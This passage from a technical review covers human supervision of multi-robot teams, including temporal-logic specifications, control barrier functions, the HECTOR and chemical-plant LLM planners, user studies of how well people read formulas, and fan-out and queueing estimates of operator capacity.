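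Zhang, Fernandez-Ayala and Dimarogonas (2024), in *Multi-robot Human-in-the-loop Control under Spatiotemporal Specifications*, replace the joystick with short commands such as "All agents follow me now". Each command has a task, a priority and a subject. Software looks up the task in a dictionary and turns it into an STL formula. "Follow me" requires the robots to come within a certain distance of the operator's current position before a deadline, without coming too close. "Now" postpones the robots' unfinished soft tasks, and "later" puts the new task after them. The operator can also ask for a number of robots without naming them, and the software then ranks the robots by distance to their next target, smoothness of their paths so far, and current workload.

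A control barrier function enforces the formulas. This is a function $b$ of the robot's state that is positive where the robot may be and negative elsewhere. The controller may only choose commands for which

$$\dot b \;\ge\; -\alpha(b)$$

where $\dot b$ is the rate at which $b$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. So $b$ may fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If a robot has to stay 1 metre from a person, the designer can set $b = d - 1$ and $\alpha(b) = 0.5\,b$. At 3 metres the robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second, at 1.2 metres only at 0.1, and at 1 metre not at all. It may still move sideways or back at any distance, which the operator of a mixed-initiative controller could not make it do with the gain at zero.

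Deadlines work the same way, except that the allowed area shrinks with time. If a robot starts 10 metres from a doorway and must be within 2 metres of it after 30 seconds, the barrier might require it to be within 6 metres after 15 seconds. A robot that moves too slowly reaches the barrier and has to speed up.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish hard tasks from soft ones, but their controller can violate either kind, with a much higher penalty for hard tasks. This makes "hard" weaker than in the work of Guo and colleagues, where breaking a hard constraint has an infinite penalty. The weaker version is practical because a controller with unbreakable constraints may have no allowed command to send to the motors. Zhang and colleagues prove that their controller can keep finding commands, assuming that somebody has allocated the tasks so that a solution exists and that communication and computing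 delays are negligible. They tested the system with three robots in an artificial laboratory vineyard.

### Choosing what to give up

A blocked passage or a new deadline can make it impossible to meet every requirement of a task. A planner can then search for a least-violating plan, one that breaks the requirements as little as possible, instead of rejecting the task. But someone has to decide whether, for example, arriving late is worse than taking a shortcut through a restricted area.

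Andersson and Dimarogonas, in *Human in the Loop Least Violating Robot Control Synthesis*, leave this to the operator. Their planner, for a single robot, measures a violation as

$$d_h = h\,d_c + (1-h)\,d_d$$

where $d_c$ is the total time by which the robot misses its deadlines, $d_d$ is the time it spends breaking rules that have no deadline, and $h$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot should reach room C within 60 seconds and keep out of a certain corridor. The permitted route takes 90 seconds. The route through the corridor takes 55, of which the robot spends 10 in the corridor itself. With $h = 0.5$, the permitted route scores 15 and the corridor scores 5, so the planner proposes the corridor. The operator can approve this, abort the task, or tell the planner to give more weight to the rules. Once $h$ drops below 0.25, the planner proposes the permitted route and arrives 30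 seconds late.

This scheme allows any rule to be broken, so it is unsuitable for rules that must always hold, such as "don't enter the room with the gas leak". It also assumes that the robot is physically able to carry out the plan. *Barrier Function-based Model Predictive Control under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Charitidou and Dimarogonas, 2021) addresses a different case, in which the requirements are compatible but the robot's actuators are too weak to meet them. Its method computes the commands that violate the requirements least.

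Asking the operator takes time. Guo and colleagues instead have the robot infer the answer from the operator's joystick input. Their planner minimises travel cost plus $\beta$ times the amount of soft violation. If avoiding a corridor adds 20 to the travel cost and going through it counts as one violation, a robot with $\beta = 30$ takes the detour and one with $\beta = 16$ takes the corridor.

After the operator has driven the robot along some route, a learning algorithm compares that route with the best plan between the same endpoints under the current $\beta$. It then updates the weight:

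$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta - \theta\,\bigl(\lambda\beta + v_{\text{operator}} - v_{\text{plan}}\bigr)$$

where $v$ is the amount of soft violation on each route, $\theta$ is the step size, and $\lambda$ keeps $\beta$ from growing too large. If the operator's route breaks the soft constraints more than the plan does, $\beta$ falls. If it breaks them less, $\beta$ usually rises. The algorithm repeats the comparison until $\beta$ settles, and it gives other routes a small artificial advantage so that the operator's route has to come out clearly best.

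In one simulation, the operator drove the robot through a corridor that it was supposed to avoid if possible. The algorithm lowered $\beta$ from 30 to 16.35, and the robot switched to a plan with less travel and more violations. In another, $\beta$ started at 0, so the robot ignored its soft task. The operator drove it to a place where part of that task could be done, and the algorithm raised $\beta$ to 11.3. In a separate test, $\beta$ started at 0 and the true preference was 15. The algorithm reached 13.4 on a graph of 25 states in 3.8 seconds and 16.5 on a graph of 100 states in about two and a half minutes. The algorithm does not need to find the exact value, because a range of weights produces the same plan. Baran, Tan and colleagues (2021) later released a software package for human-in-the-loop planning under LTL tasks, and Yu and colleagues used it to plan for their three robots.

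The algorithm learns from every detour, including those that don't reflect a preference. If an operator uses the corridor once because a colleague is mopping the other one, the algorithm still lowers $\beta$. Because $\beta$ is a single number covering the whole soft formula, lowering it also makes the robot more likely to break every other soft rule. To relax only the corridor rule, an operator would do better to edit the formula.

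### Interrupting one robot in a team plan

Pulling one robot out of a team can stall robots that the operator did not redirect. In the two-robot inspection, robot 2 may enter C only after robot 1 has inspected B. If the operator sends robot 1 elsewhere before it reaches B, robot 2 waits in the passage for a message that never comes. Robot 2 has no fault to report, and the formula has not yet been violated because it contains no deadline. The same command would not have stalled robot 2 if the operator had given it just after robot 1 inspected B.

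Restarting an interrupted plan makes the robots repeat work they have already finished. *A Mechanism for Smoothly Handling Human Interrupts in Team Oriented Plans* (Farinelli, Marchi and colleagues, 2015) avoids this by building interrupts into the plan. The plan is written as a Petri net whose tokens carry data, such as which robot a token represents. An interrupt moves the plan onto a branch that deals with the situation and then leads back into the original plan. The net still records what the team has done, so the robots can carry on from there. In the inspection, a branch could pass room B to robot 2, or keep the job open until robot 1 returned. However, the designer has to anticipate each kind of interrupt.

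Giving each robot its own task, as Yu and colleagues do, removes much of this dependence, but not all of it, because one robot's task can refer to another robot. If robot 1 must stay within 2 metres of robot 2 and the operator sends robot 2 away, robot 1 has to abandon whatever else it was doing. Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Multi-Agent Systems*, study teams in which separately assigned tasks may be impossible to satisfy together.

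### HECTOR: changing the work of 80 robots

HECTOR, the planner by Wang and colleagues, handles changes by replanning. The operator issues one of four requests and never steers a robot. The panel for these requests sits next to a map, a task graph and a timeline for each team.

| Request | What the operator changes | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|
| New mission | Adds a task, by voice, text or template | Translates it into LTL and adds it to the search |
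| Cancellation | Withdraws an unfinished mission | Drops plans that depend on it, but keeps tasks already running |
| New deadline or priority | Makes a mission more or less urgent | Ranks the candidate plans again |
| Manual reassignment | Sends particular robots to a mission | Forms the teams again around that choice |

Planning happens in layers. The planner first decides how many teams to form, which tasks each team will do and how many robots of each type it needs. It then picks the individual robots and may add spares in case some fail or a task is larger than expected. Within each team, the robots divide up the subtasks, including ones they discover as they work. The operator's requests go to the upper layers, so nobody has to work out which robot drives where when a priority changes.

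HECTOR's planner assigns only a few tasks at a time, six in the main simulation. A version that assigned all known tasks at once finished the work about as quickly, but its longest round of planning took 416 seconds, compared with 0.76 seconds for HECTOR. The planner starts a new round when the teams have finished more than half of the tasks in the current plan, when the operator adds or changes a mission, or when a team reports that it can't carry out its task.

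In the main simulation, 80 robots of three types worked in an area of 260 by 42 metres. They delivered goods, searched for targets and surrounded moving ones. They completed 32 tasks with 482 subtasks in 180.4 seconds of mission time. The planner ran 12 times, taking 0.36 seconds on average and 0.87 at most, and formed 49 teams.

In this run, the operator raised the priority of a search at 15 seconds. The team that would have done it was busy with another search, so the planner left that team alone and formed a new one. At 140 seconds the operator asked to raise the priority of task 30 and also to send ten robots to task 27, which would have left too few robots of that type for task 30. HECTOR displayed the conflict and prompted the operator to choose between the two requests, and the operator chose task 30.

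These warnings come from checks the planner already makes. If no assignment can satisfy the requests, the planner reports the type of constraint and the missions or robots involved, then waits for the operator to revise the requests before it replans. The checks can't detect that an operator has cancelled the wrong mission, because that request doesn't conflict with anything. If the operator is slow to answer, teams that finish their work while the planner waits may have nothing to do.

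Wang and colleagues call these simulations "human-in-the-loop", but they do not report how many people took part or any measurements of workload, response time or mistakes. The operator moved robot 21 to a delivery at 22 seconds, cancelled a task at 24 seconds, and sent robot 42 to help with a search at 25 seconds. It is hard to believe that someone watching 80 robots noticed three separate problems and picked those robots within three seconds. Wang and colleagues say that the operator issued the commands in real time, but the commands could still have been prepared beforehand.

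The comparisons of HECTOR with other planners, and the larger runs in which up to 170 robots completed 100 tasks with simulated failures, test the planning method and leave out the operator. They are good evidence that HECTOR can replan in about a second when a request arrives, but they provide very little evidence about whether a person can find the right request to make.

### Refusing to interrupt a running task

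HECTOR never takes a team off a task that has started, a rule called non-preemption. When an operator cancels a mission, the planner removes the tasks that haven't begun and lets those in progress finish.

This rule keeps the team from constantly switching tasks. With twelve rounds of planning in 180 seconds, the planner may find a slightly better arrangement every 15 seconds. Without the rule, it could send a team halfway through one delivery to another, then call it back 15 seconds later. Robots that keep travelling between half-finished jobs get less done than robots that follow a mediocre plan to the end. Some tasks are also dangerous to abandon. If two robots are carrying a beam and one leaves, the other may drop it.

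But the non-preemption rule means that none of the four requests can stop a task that is already being executed. In a second simulation, with 12 drones delivering relief supplies, the operator cancelled a routine delivery that was obstructing an urgent rescue. If the drone had already begun the delivery, it would have had to finish before moving out of the way. Wang and colleagues do not describe how the planner would treat that case. In the 80-robot run, cancelling task 6 at 24 seconds "terminated" it, although the planner had given it to a team at 15 seconds. The team may still have been travelling, which doesn't count as execution.

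Waits were short in these simulations because tasks took 37 seconds on average from release to completion. If a task is to search a whole building, the operator might have to wait an hour. Letting teams leave between subtasks would shorten the wait. The tasks in the main run had about 15 subtasks each, so a team could stop after its current delivery instead of finishing all of them.

In an emergency even that is too slow, and the operator needs a stop that bypasses the planner, like the one the safety observers carried in the tunnel trials. The stop has to be designed for each kind of robot. A wheeled robot can brake, but a drone has to hover or land, and two robots carrying a beam have to put it down together. The stop also has to be reported to the planner. Otherwise the plan still relies on the stopped robots, and other teams wait for work that nobody is doing.

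### When the operator is right and the map is wrong

A mixed-initiative controller blocks a command that is unsafe according to the map, the formula and the robot's estimate of its own position. If all three are right, the controller protects the robot from a tired or careless operator. If any of them is wrong, it can allow a dangerous command or block a good one. For example, suppose rubble has blocked every permitted way out, but a corridor marked as closed is actually sound. The operator sees this on a camera and pushes the stick forward, but the controller stops the robot 95 centimetres short of the only exit.

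A map that wrongly shows a corridor as open is easier to correct than one that wrongly shows it as forbidden. In one simulation by Guo and colleagues, the map showed a blocked corridor as open. The operator drove the robot to the blockage, the robot sensed it, and the planner chose another route. This worked because the controller let the robot approach the blockage. If the map had shown an open corridor as forbidden, the controller would have kept the robot out, and the error could have lasted the whole mission unless the robot's sensors could see into the corridor from a distance.

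Whether blocking is worthwhile depends on how often the blocked operator is right. Let $p$ be the share of blocked commands that were in fact correct. Blocking is better on average if

$$(1-p)\times\text{cost of obeying a wrong command} \;>\; p\times\text{cost of blocking a right one}$$

If one in ten blocked commands is correct, blocking is still better unless stopping a good command does more than nine times as much harm as obeying a bad one. In a warehouse with an accurate map, the fraction of blocked commands that are correct, $p$, is probably tiny. In a collapsed building, where the map is out of date and the operator may be looking at live video, $p$ could be large, and blocking a good command might lead to someone's death.

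The experiments don't show what $p$ is. Guo and colleagues had the operator drive towards a room that really was off limits, and Yu and colleagues had a person steer a robot into themselves. Both commands were deliberately bad, and the model was right. An experiment could test the opposite case by giving the operator correct information that contradicts the map and measuring how much blocking the operator's command hurts the task.

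A controller can also block too much when the map is correct. Janwani, Daş and colleagues (2023), in *A Learning-Based Framework for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a safety filter for human-driven vehicles in places such as rough terrain. The filter keeps the vehicle in states from which a backup controller could keep it safe, given the limits of its motors. With a very cautious backup, the filter blocks manoeuvres that a less cautious one could have handled. Janwani and colleagues therefore prepared several backups and trained a classifier to choose continually between them based on what the driver seems to be trying to do. This gives the driver more freedom while keeping the safety guarantee, but it doesn't help if the map puts a cliff edge in the wrong place.

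Another approach is to change who is in control. *Trust-Based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (Wang, Humphrey and colleagues, 2018) switches between automatic and manual motion planning according to a computed estimate of the human's trust in the robot. This allows the person to take over, but an estimate based on past performance tends to lag behind events. If a robot drives well for forty minutes and then slips and loses track of its position, the estimate will still be high at that moment.

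It would be more useful to separate the limits by their source. When a robot detects a person half a metre ahead, the limit is based on current evidence, and there is rarely a good reason to let an operator override it. A line drawn on a map last week is much weaker evidence. The operator could be allowed to remove such a line after confirming the change, and the planner could then compute a new forbidden set. The operator first has to know that a rule is responsible, because a robot that doesn't respond to the joystick looks much like one with a bad radio link. HECTOR's warnings identify the constraint that makes a set of requests impossible, and *Event-Based Signal Temporal Logic Synthesis for Single and Multi-Robot Tasks* (Gundana and Kress-Gazit, 2020) also includes automatic feedback to the user. In the system by Guo and colleagues, the operator sets the hard constraints before launch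 and can add only temporary tasks afterwards, so an operator who finds out during the mission that the corridor is safe has no command for correcting the rule.

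## Experiments on turning human intent into specifications

Researchers who use temporal logic often claim that people can read a formula and check that it matches what they intended. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, looked for evidence of this and found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic specifications interpretable or made a similar claim. None reported an experiment in which anyone other than the authors tried to interpret a specification.

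### Reading and writing LTL

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) trace their study, *Little Tricky Logic*, to a talk on robot planning that two of them attended. The speaker's introduction to linear temporal logic (LTL) contained a mistake that only those two noticed. They and their colleagues then ran four rounds of tests over two years. In the first, 90 students wrote and answered questions, which produced a pool of questions that people tended to get wrong. A selection of these went to 57 more students and 29 researchers who had used LTL before. In the last round, 11 students explained their reasoning aloud as they answered similar questions.

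| Group | Wrong answers, English to LTL | Wrong answers, LTL to English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |

Writing formulas was about twice as error-prone as reading them, and an operator who specifies a task has to write one.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". Without the $G$, the request-and-response rule $G(p \Rightarrow F\,q)$ covers only a request made at the first step, so the robots could ignore all later ones. Many people also misread "until". Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 thought that $p\;U\;q$ does not require $q$ to ever happen. Someone who reads $\neg c\;U\;b$ this way would think that the robots may skip room B as long as they stay out of C.

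Another mistake is harder to spot. When asked to write that a light is on in exactly one state, some people wrote $F(r \wedge X\,G\,\neg r)$, or "eventually the light is on and from the next step it is always off". If $r$ means that a robot is in a certain room, the robot could go in and out five times and still satisfy this formula, because it doesn't restrict what happens before the last visit. A correct version is $\neg r\;U\;(r \wedge X\,G\,\neg r)$. Researchers made this kind of mistake too, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

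The paper itself contains a small mistake of this kind. It describes $G(r)\;U\;(\neg r)$, which several students wrote, as impossible to satisfy, but by the definition of "until", the formula is true whenever the light is off at the first step.

The participants had no software for trying out their formulas, and such software would probably have caught some of the errors. All the students took the same course at one university, and each researcher wrote only two formulas, so the percentages may not carry over to other groups. However, the same misunderstandings appeared in every round.

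### Judging what a formula allows

An operator can understand every symbol in a formula and still miss a behavior that it permits. Siu and colleagues tested whether people notice such behaviors. They showed each of 62 participants 30 games of capture the flag on a grid, each with an STL specification for the blue team. To win, blue had to fetch the flag and bring it home without running into any of the red players, who never moved. Participants had to say whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win. If not, they had to say whether no plan could satisfy it or some permitted plan would lose.

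On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 answers right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would give 33%. But half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so a participant who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Many participants leaned toward judging specifications valid. They were usually right about the valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. An operator who did the same would approve a specification because it allows a good route, without noticing that it also allows a dangerous one.

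Replacing the symbols with indented English text or a decision tree did not significantly improve accuracy, although participants preferred the text. Shorter formulas were not significantly easier either, but all the formulas were fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols. The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods tended to do somewhat better. They were also very confident, and equally so when they were wrong.

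The game was new to all the participants, and a wrong answer cost them 67 cents. An operator who works with the same robots every day would know better which specifications tend to cause trouble, and would have more reason to be careful. Siu and colleagues therefore don't use their figures to predict how well operators would do on the job.

Training has not solved the problem so far. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested active learning, a standard teaching method in which people work through problems instead of only reading instructions. Participants had no active learning, active learning, or active learning with feedback. Overall accuracy was 65%, with no significant difference between the three conditions. The teaching therefore doesn't explain why accuracy was higher than the 45% in the earlier experiment.

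### Asking about behavior instead of formulas

Siu and colleagues proposed showing people examples of the behavior a specification produces, or letting them choose between several specifications, but had not tested either idea. Showing a successful run might even make things worse, since people already seem to stop at the first good plan. A bad run that the formula permits would be more informative. For "enter the room exactly once", software could show a robot that goes in, leaves and goes in again, then ask the operator whether that is acceptable, which the operator can answer without knowing any logic.

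*CEDAR* (2026) describes a system that learns an automaton partly from such judgments. A person supplies counterexamples, which are behaviors the current automaton classifies wrongly, and an algorithm corrects the automaton. In the video game Minecraft, the rule "sleep at night" took eight counterexamples, "mining only at night" took five, and "stay in windswept forest" took four. One expert, who was also an author, supplied all of them, so the results don't show how well a newcomer would do. A wrong counterexample can lead the algorithm to learn the wrong rule.

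### From a sentence to a checked plan

An operator can describe a task in ordinary words instead of formal notation, and a language model then writes a formula, a plan or both. Li, An and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems*, surveyed this work and sorted it into task planning, motion planning, low-level action and human intervention. They warn that a well-written plan can be impossible to carry out. In one test they cite, GPT-4 had to find routes for eight agents sharing a map. It succeeded 20% of the time on a map of a room and never in a maze. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models may do much better, but a separate program can check any model's plan.

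Suppose a language model plans the two-robot inspection, in which the robots must visit room B before room C. It sends robot 2 through the passage D to C while robot 1 waits in the hall, and then has robot 1 inspect B. The checker runs this plan through the task automaton step by step. At step 2, robot 2 is in C before either robot has visited B, so the automaton moves to *Failed*. The checker can return the plan to the model with the failed step and the broken rule, and the model can try again.

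Now suppose the language model also wrote the formula. The operator said "inspect B, then C, and keep out of the corridor", and the model translated this as

$$\psi = G\,\neg x \;\wedge\; F(b \wedge F\,c).$$

This is a natural translation, but it only requires somebody to be in C when B is inspected or later, and does not forbid an earlier visit. The table shows the same plan evaluated against the correct formula $\varphi$ and against $\psi$.

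| Step | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | True propositions | State for $\varphi$ | $\psi$ satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H | H | none | Start | Not yet |
| 1 | H | D | none | Start | Not yet |
| 2 | H | C | $c$ | Failed | Not yet |
| 3 | B | C | $b$, $c$ | Failed | Yes, if both robots then stay put |

With $\psi$ as the specification, the checker correctly accepts the plan, because the plan satisfies $\psi$. The checker compares the plan only with the formula, not with the operator's sentence. Translating the formula back into English may not reveal the mistake either, since "inspect B, then C" is a fair description of both formulas. The mistake is easiest to see in the plan, where a robot enters C first.

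A person can approve the robots' work before planning, after it, or both. Before planning, the operator confirms what the robots have found and what they should do about it. This stops mistakes early, but the operator can't yet see the consequences. After planning, the operator can see the consequences and accepts a plan, edits it, or chooses between several. By then, however, a wrong label may be hard to notice among many reasonable steps.

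### A chemical plant with 40 robots

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, built a system with both kinds of approval and tested it on simulated emergencies at a chemical plant. When a robot's camera picks up something relevant, software labels it as a task, such as a fire or an injured person, or as a resource, such as water. The operator can correct the label. A planner then divides the tasks among groups of robots. It adds one task at a time and considers only tasks for which the automaton has a valid transition, so it never produces an order that the formula forbids.

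For each task, the language model receives the closest match from a library of emergency procedures and writes one or more sequences of subtasks. The operator can confirm or revise the sequences by text or voice. An optimizer chooses a sequence and assigns its subtasks to robots, and the operator can drag a subtask from one robot to another.

Chen and colleagues mostly describe corrections that an automaton could not make. In one case the software had labelled a container of disinfectant as a fire extinguisher, which would have made a rescue fail. In another it had classified green smoke as a resource, and an expert relabelled it as a toxic gas fire. Both errors concern what the propositions refer to, so a plan based on them could have followed every ordering rule.

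The formula for the chemical plant came from human experts, who wrote it from the emergency procedures. According to Chen and colleagues, it gives rescues priority over all other tasks. The printed version contains this requirement, where *tp* and *poi* stand for a trapped and a poisoned person and *res* for a rescue:

$$G\bigl((tp \vee poi)\;U\;(res \wedge monitor)\bigr)$$

Read literally, it requires that at every moment either somebody is in danger or a monitored rescue is under way. The robots would violate it by getting everyone to safety and moving on to other work. The rest of the formula doesn't put rescues first either, because it allows robots to put out a fire while someone is still trapped. The task order that Chen and colleagues print next to the formula does put rescues first, so the software may have worked as intended. But if specialists can publish a formula that omits their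 main safety priority, an operator in an emergency is unlikely to notice a similar mistake.

In the main simulation, one operator supervised 40 robots in five groups. The paper's supplement instead gives the number as 20, followed by a list that adds up to 21. Over 11 minutes, the system handled 41 tasks made up of 155 subtasks, including 16 rescues and 11 fires. Chen and colleagues report that the robots carried out all of them in the required order.

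The robots could also change plans when something they needed was missing. For one gas fire, the best method needed a metal mesh. A drone searched for two minutes without finding one, so the system switched to water. The drone found a source within 35 seconds, and a ground robot fetched and sprayed the water in another 30 seconds.

The operator made 140 inputs during the run, about one every five seconds, most often to identify or verify what the robots had detected. This is a lot for a system meant to need only "sparse, high-level" guidance. An operator working at that pace has little time to check whether a detection is right, and in the capture-the-flag experiment people tended to approve bad specifications even without that time pressure.

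Chen and colleagues also report that their system reduces human interactions by 77%, from an average of 3.49 to 0.79, but they do not state clearly what the average is taken over. The main run used 140 inputs, which is 3.4 per task or 0.9 per subtask. This roughly matches the claim if the average is per subtask, but if it is per task, the run needed about as many inputs as manual planning.

### How much the human check adds

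Chen and colleagues compared their system with seven other planners that use language models, running ten trials at each of three difficulty levels. Their system completed 96% of tasks, and the best competitor completed 76%. The abstract reports this difference of 20 percentage points as a 26% improvement, which is the relative gain. Their system also finished 72.6 tasks on average, while the next best, LiP-LLM, finished 31.3. Both systems combine a language model with an optimizer.

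Some of that lead comes from human help. Chen and colleagues describe only two of the seven competitors as including a human check, and LiP-LLM is not one of them. In a separate test, they removed parts of their own system one at a time.

| Version | Plan quality (out of 10) | Finished tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 9.8 | 97.6 |
| Without the human check | 5.9 | 57.4 |
| Without the library of procedures | 5.4 | 47.3 |

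Removing the human check cut the number of finished tasks by 41%. If the same cut applied to the comparison with LiP-LLM, the system would have finished about 43 tasks without the check. That is still more than LiP-LLM's 31.3, but most of the lead would be gone.

The language model's success rate for generating plans stayed at 100% in all three versions, but the plans were much worse without the human check. This fits the idea that an automated check can confirm that a plan is well formed, but a person is needed to judge whether it is good.

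Chen and colleagues do not say who did the checking in this test. They scored plans by comparing them with experts' answers, so a checker who knew what the experts would do could raise the score considerably. In their study with volunteers, the experts averaged 9.8, the same as the full system in this test, and the other participants averaged 9.0. The drop from 9.8 to 5.9 may therefore reflect the benefit of an expert's check, and an ordinary operator's check may help less.

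The counts of finished tasks are also hard to interpret, because they aren't closely tied to whether the language model produced a usable plan. When Chen and colleagues tried different language models, the smallest had a 0% success rate at generating plans but still finished 28 tasks. A small Llama model succeeded 14% of the time and finished 60, while GPT-5 succeeded every time and finished 44.

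### Eighteen volunteers and a claim about stress

For the user study, Chen and colleagues recruited 18 volunteers, three of whom had relevant professional expertise. After training, each worked through three scenarios of increasing difficulty. The researchers compared planning with the system to planning entirely by hand. They recorded heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with sweating and is a sign of stress. Participants also filled in NASA-TLX after each trial.

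With the system, average plan quality rose from 7.9 to 9.0, and the non-experts' planning time fell from 101 to 48 seconds. The non-experts used the interactive features an average of 0.3 times, compared with 1.1 for the experts. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to the non-experts' unfamiliarity with the field. The non-experts may also have used the features less because they accepted what the language model suggested. An experiment could separate these explanations by planting known errors in the plans and counting how many each group caught.

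According to the abstract, the system "lowers physiological stress by 49%". In the body of the paper, 49% is the fall in NASA-TLX ratings, which are self-reported. The other reductions are much smaller, at 11.2% for psychological stress and 11.5% for cognitive workload. The 11.5% figure matches a fall from 2.6 to 2.3, which is a questionnaire result in the text but skin conductance in the caption of the same graph. If the study quantified a physiological effect, it was probably around 11%.

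A reduction in reported workload is plausible, since planning every subtask by hand is tedious. But the comparison with fully manual planning can't show which part of the system helped. A list of ready-made emergency procedures, without a language model or temporal logic, would also have saved the participants a lot of work. Chen and colleagues don't report whether half the participants used the system first and half planned by hand first, so practice may account for some of the difference. With only three experts, the comparison between experts and non-experts is very uncertain.

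### Eight robots in a miniature plant

Chen and colleagues also ran the system on real robots in a 16 by 14 metre model plant. Two drones, four wheeled robots and two legged robots dealt with four fires, three injured people and a chemical leak. In the ten-minute trial described in detail, the robots completed all eight tasks and their 33 subtasks. Chen and colleagues report a 100% success rate for the hardware experiment. Reported workload was 56% lower than in a fully manual trial.

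Three operators supervised these eight robots, whereas one operator supervised 40 in the simulation. Together they made about 50 inputs per trial, or 1.5 per subtask, compared with 0.9 in the simulation. The trials show that the software can run on real robots, but they provide no evidence that one person could direct 40 of them.

The conditions were also favorable, since a motion-capture system helped track the robots' positions and the robots carried out preprogrammed actions. To repair the leaking tank, an operator watching live video selected "fix", and a legged robot pressed its foot against the breach. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that current robots cannot perform some of the actions in their plans, and that the system assumes continuous communication.

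The rule that rescues come first, as Chen and colleagues state it, doesn't specify whether robots should abandon a fire they are already fighting. This question came up seven minutes into the trial, when a wheeled robot found an injured person but its group had no robot that could carry out a rescue. Within seconds, the system passed the task to another group and placed it after the fire that this group was already fighting. The rescue began 70 seconds later, when the fire was out.

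## How many robots one person can supervise

The number of robots one operator can supervise, called fan-out, depends mostly on how long each robot can work without help and how long it takes to help one. Researchers estimate fan-out from these two times. The simplest estimate is often too high because it leaves out the time robots spend waiting for the operator.

### Neglect time and fan-out

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich assume that a robot becomes less effective the longer its operator ignores it. The designer chooses a minimum acceptable effectiveness, and the robot's neglect time is how long it stays above that minimum without attention. Their example is a robot that drives in a given compass direction until it reaches a tree or a rock, then stops. Its neglect time is shorter on ground with more obstacles, so a measurement from one place may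 not apply in another.

Interaction time is how long the operator needs to get the robot working acceptably again. Suppose the neglect time $NT$ is 60 seconds and the interaction time $IT$ is 15 seconds. One cycle lasts 75 seconds and occupies the operator for 15 of them, or a fifth of the time. Five such robots would keep the operator fully busy:

$$FO = \frac{NT+IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT}+1 = \frac{60}{15}+1 = 5$$

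The "plus one" is the robot that the operator is helping while the other four work alone.

A higher fan-out doesn't always mean the robots get more done. If the robots drive at half speed, they take twice as long to reach an obstacle, and fan-out rises from five to nine. Eight robots are then moving at any moment instead of four, but together they cover no more ground.

Olsen and Goodrich also warn that instructions written in formal logic may keep a robot working for much longer, but that the effort of writing them can cancel the gain. If a formula takes five minutes to write and keeps one robot busy for ten, fan-out is only 10/5 + 1, or three.

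### Adding the time robots spend waiting

The simple formula assumes that the operator attends to every robot the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the waiting time $WT$ to the interaction time:

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT+WT}+1$$

In the example, 15 seconds of waiting lowers the answer from five robots to 60/30 + 1, or three.

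Cummings and Mitchell's $WT$ includes both the time a robot waits in a queue while the operator helps another robot and the time it waits because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. The formula fits the second kind of waiting well. If the operator sits idle for 15 seconds before noticing each request, every request takes up 30 seconds of the operator's time.

The formula fits queueing less well, because the operator loses no time when one robot waits while another is being helped. With a perfectly regular schedule, adding a sixth robot to the original five would make each robot wait 15 seconds per cycle. The operator would always be busy and could still serve all six, although the robots would spend more time below the acceptable level. But the formula would give a limit of three. Cummings and Mitchell describe their result as a conservative upper bound rather than an exact prediction.

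An experiment with 12 participants, nine of whom had some piloting experience, measured waiting. Each participant supervised four simulated aircraft that were attacking targets on a schedule. Each used one of four displays, ranging from a table of times to a system that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Everyone completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13.

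Problems that nobody had noticed caused 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Typically, an aircraft circled needlessly because the participant had forgotten to fire, or flew into a danger zone because the participant hadn't tried to redirect it. When Cummings and Mitchell put the measured waiting times into the formula, estimated capacity fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the display, with the smallest drop for the most automated one.

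Only three people used each display, so the differences between displays are uncertain. The capacity estimates come from the formula, and nobody tested whether a participant could supervise that many aircraft. Every participant had exactly four, and waiting times would probably change with the number of aircraft, so the measured times may not apply to larger or smaller teams.

### The operator as a single server

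Another way to estimate capacity is to use queueing theory, which treats the operator as a single server, like the only cashier in a shop, and each robot as a customer who returns after a while. This model is reasonable for difficult problems, since Cummings and Mitchell cite evidence that people solve complex problems one at a time.

Suppose ten robots each run for ten minutes and then need one minute of help. If their requests are perfectly spaced, no robot waits, and the operator is busy for ten minutes of each 11-minute cycle, or 91% of the time. The fan-out formula would allow an eleventh robot, which would keep the operator busy all the time.

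Real requests are irregular. The table shows the results when running times and request lengths both vary randomly around the same averages, following the exponential distribution that is standard in queueing models.

| Robots | Operator busy | Average wait before help starts | Robots working on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 28 s | 4.4 |
| 8 | 66% | 65 s | 6.6 |
| 10 | 79% | 104 s | 7.9 |
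| 11 | 84% | 129 s | 8.4 |
| 15 | 96% | 274 s | 9.6 |

With ten robots, the operator is now busy 79% of the time instead of 91%, because a robot waiting for help can't make another request. The operator has more free time, but the robots do less work, since about two of the ten are stopped at any moment.

Each added robot also brings less benefit than the last. Going from 10 robots to 15 adds fewer than two working robots and more than doubles the average wait. The average number working can never exceed 10, because the operator can restart only one robot per minute.

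A sensible team size is well below the number of robots that would keep the operator constantly busy. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. In this model, an operator stays below that level with eight robots but exceeds it with nine, whereas the simple formula allows 11.

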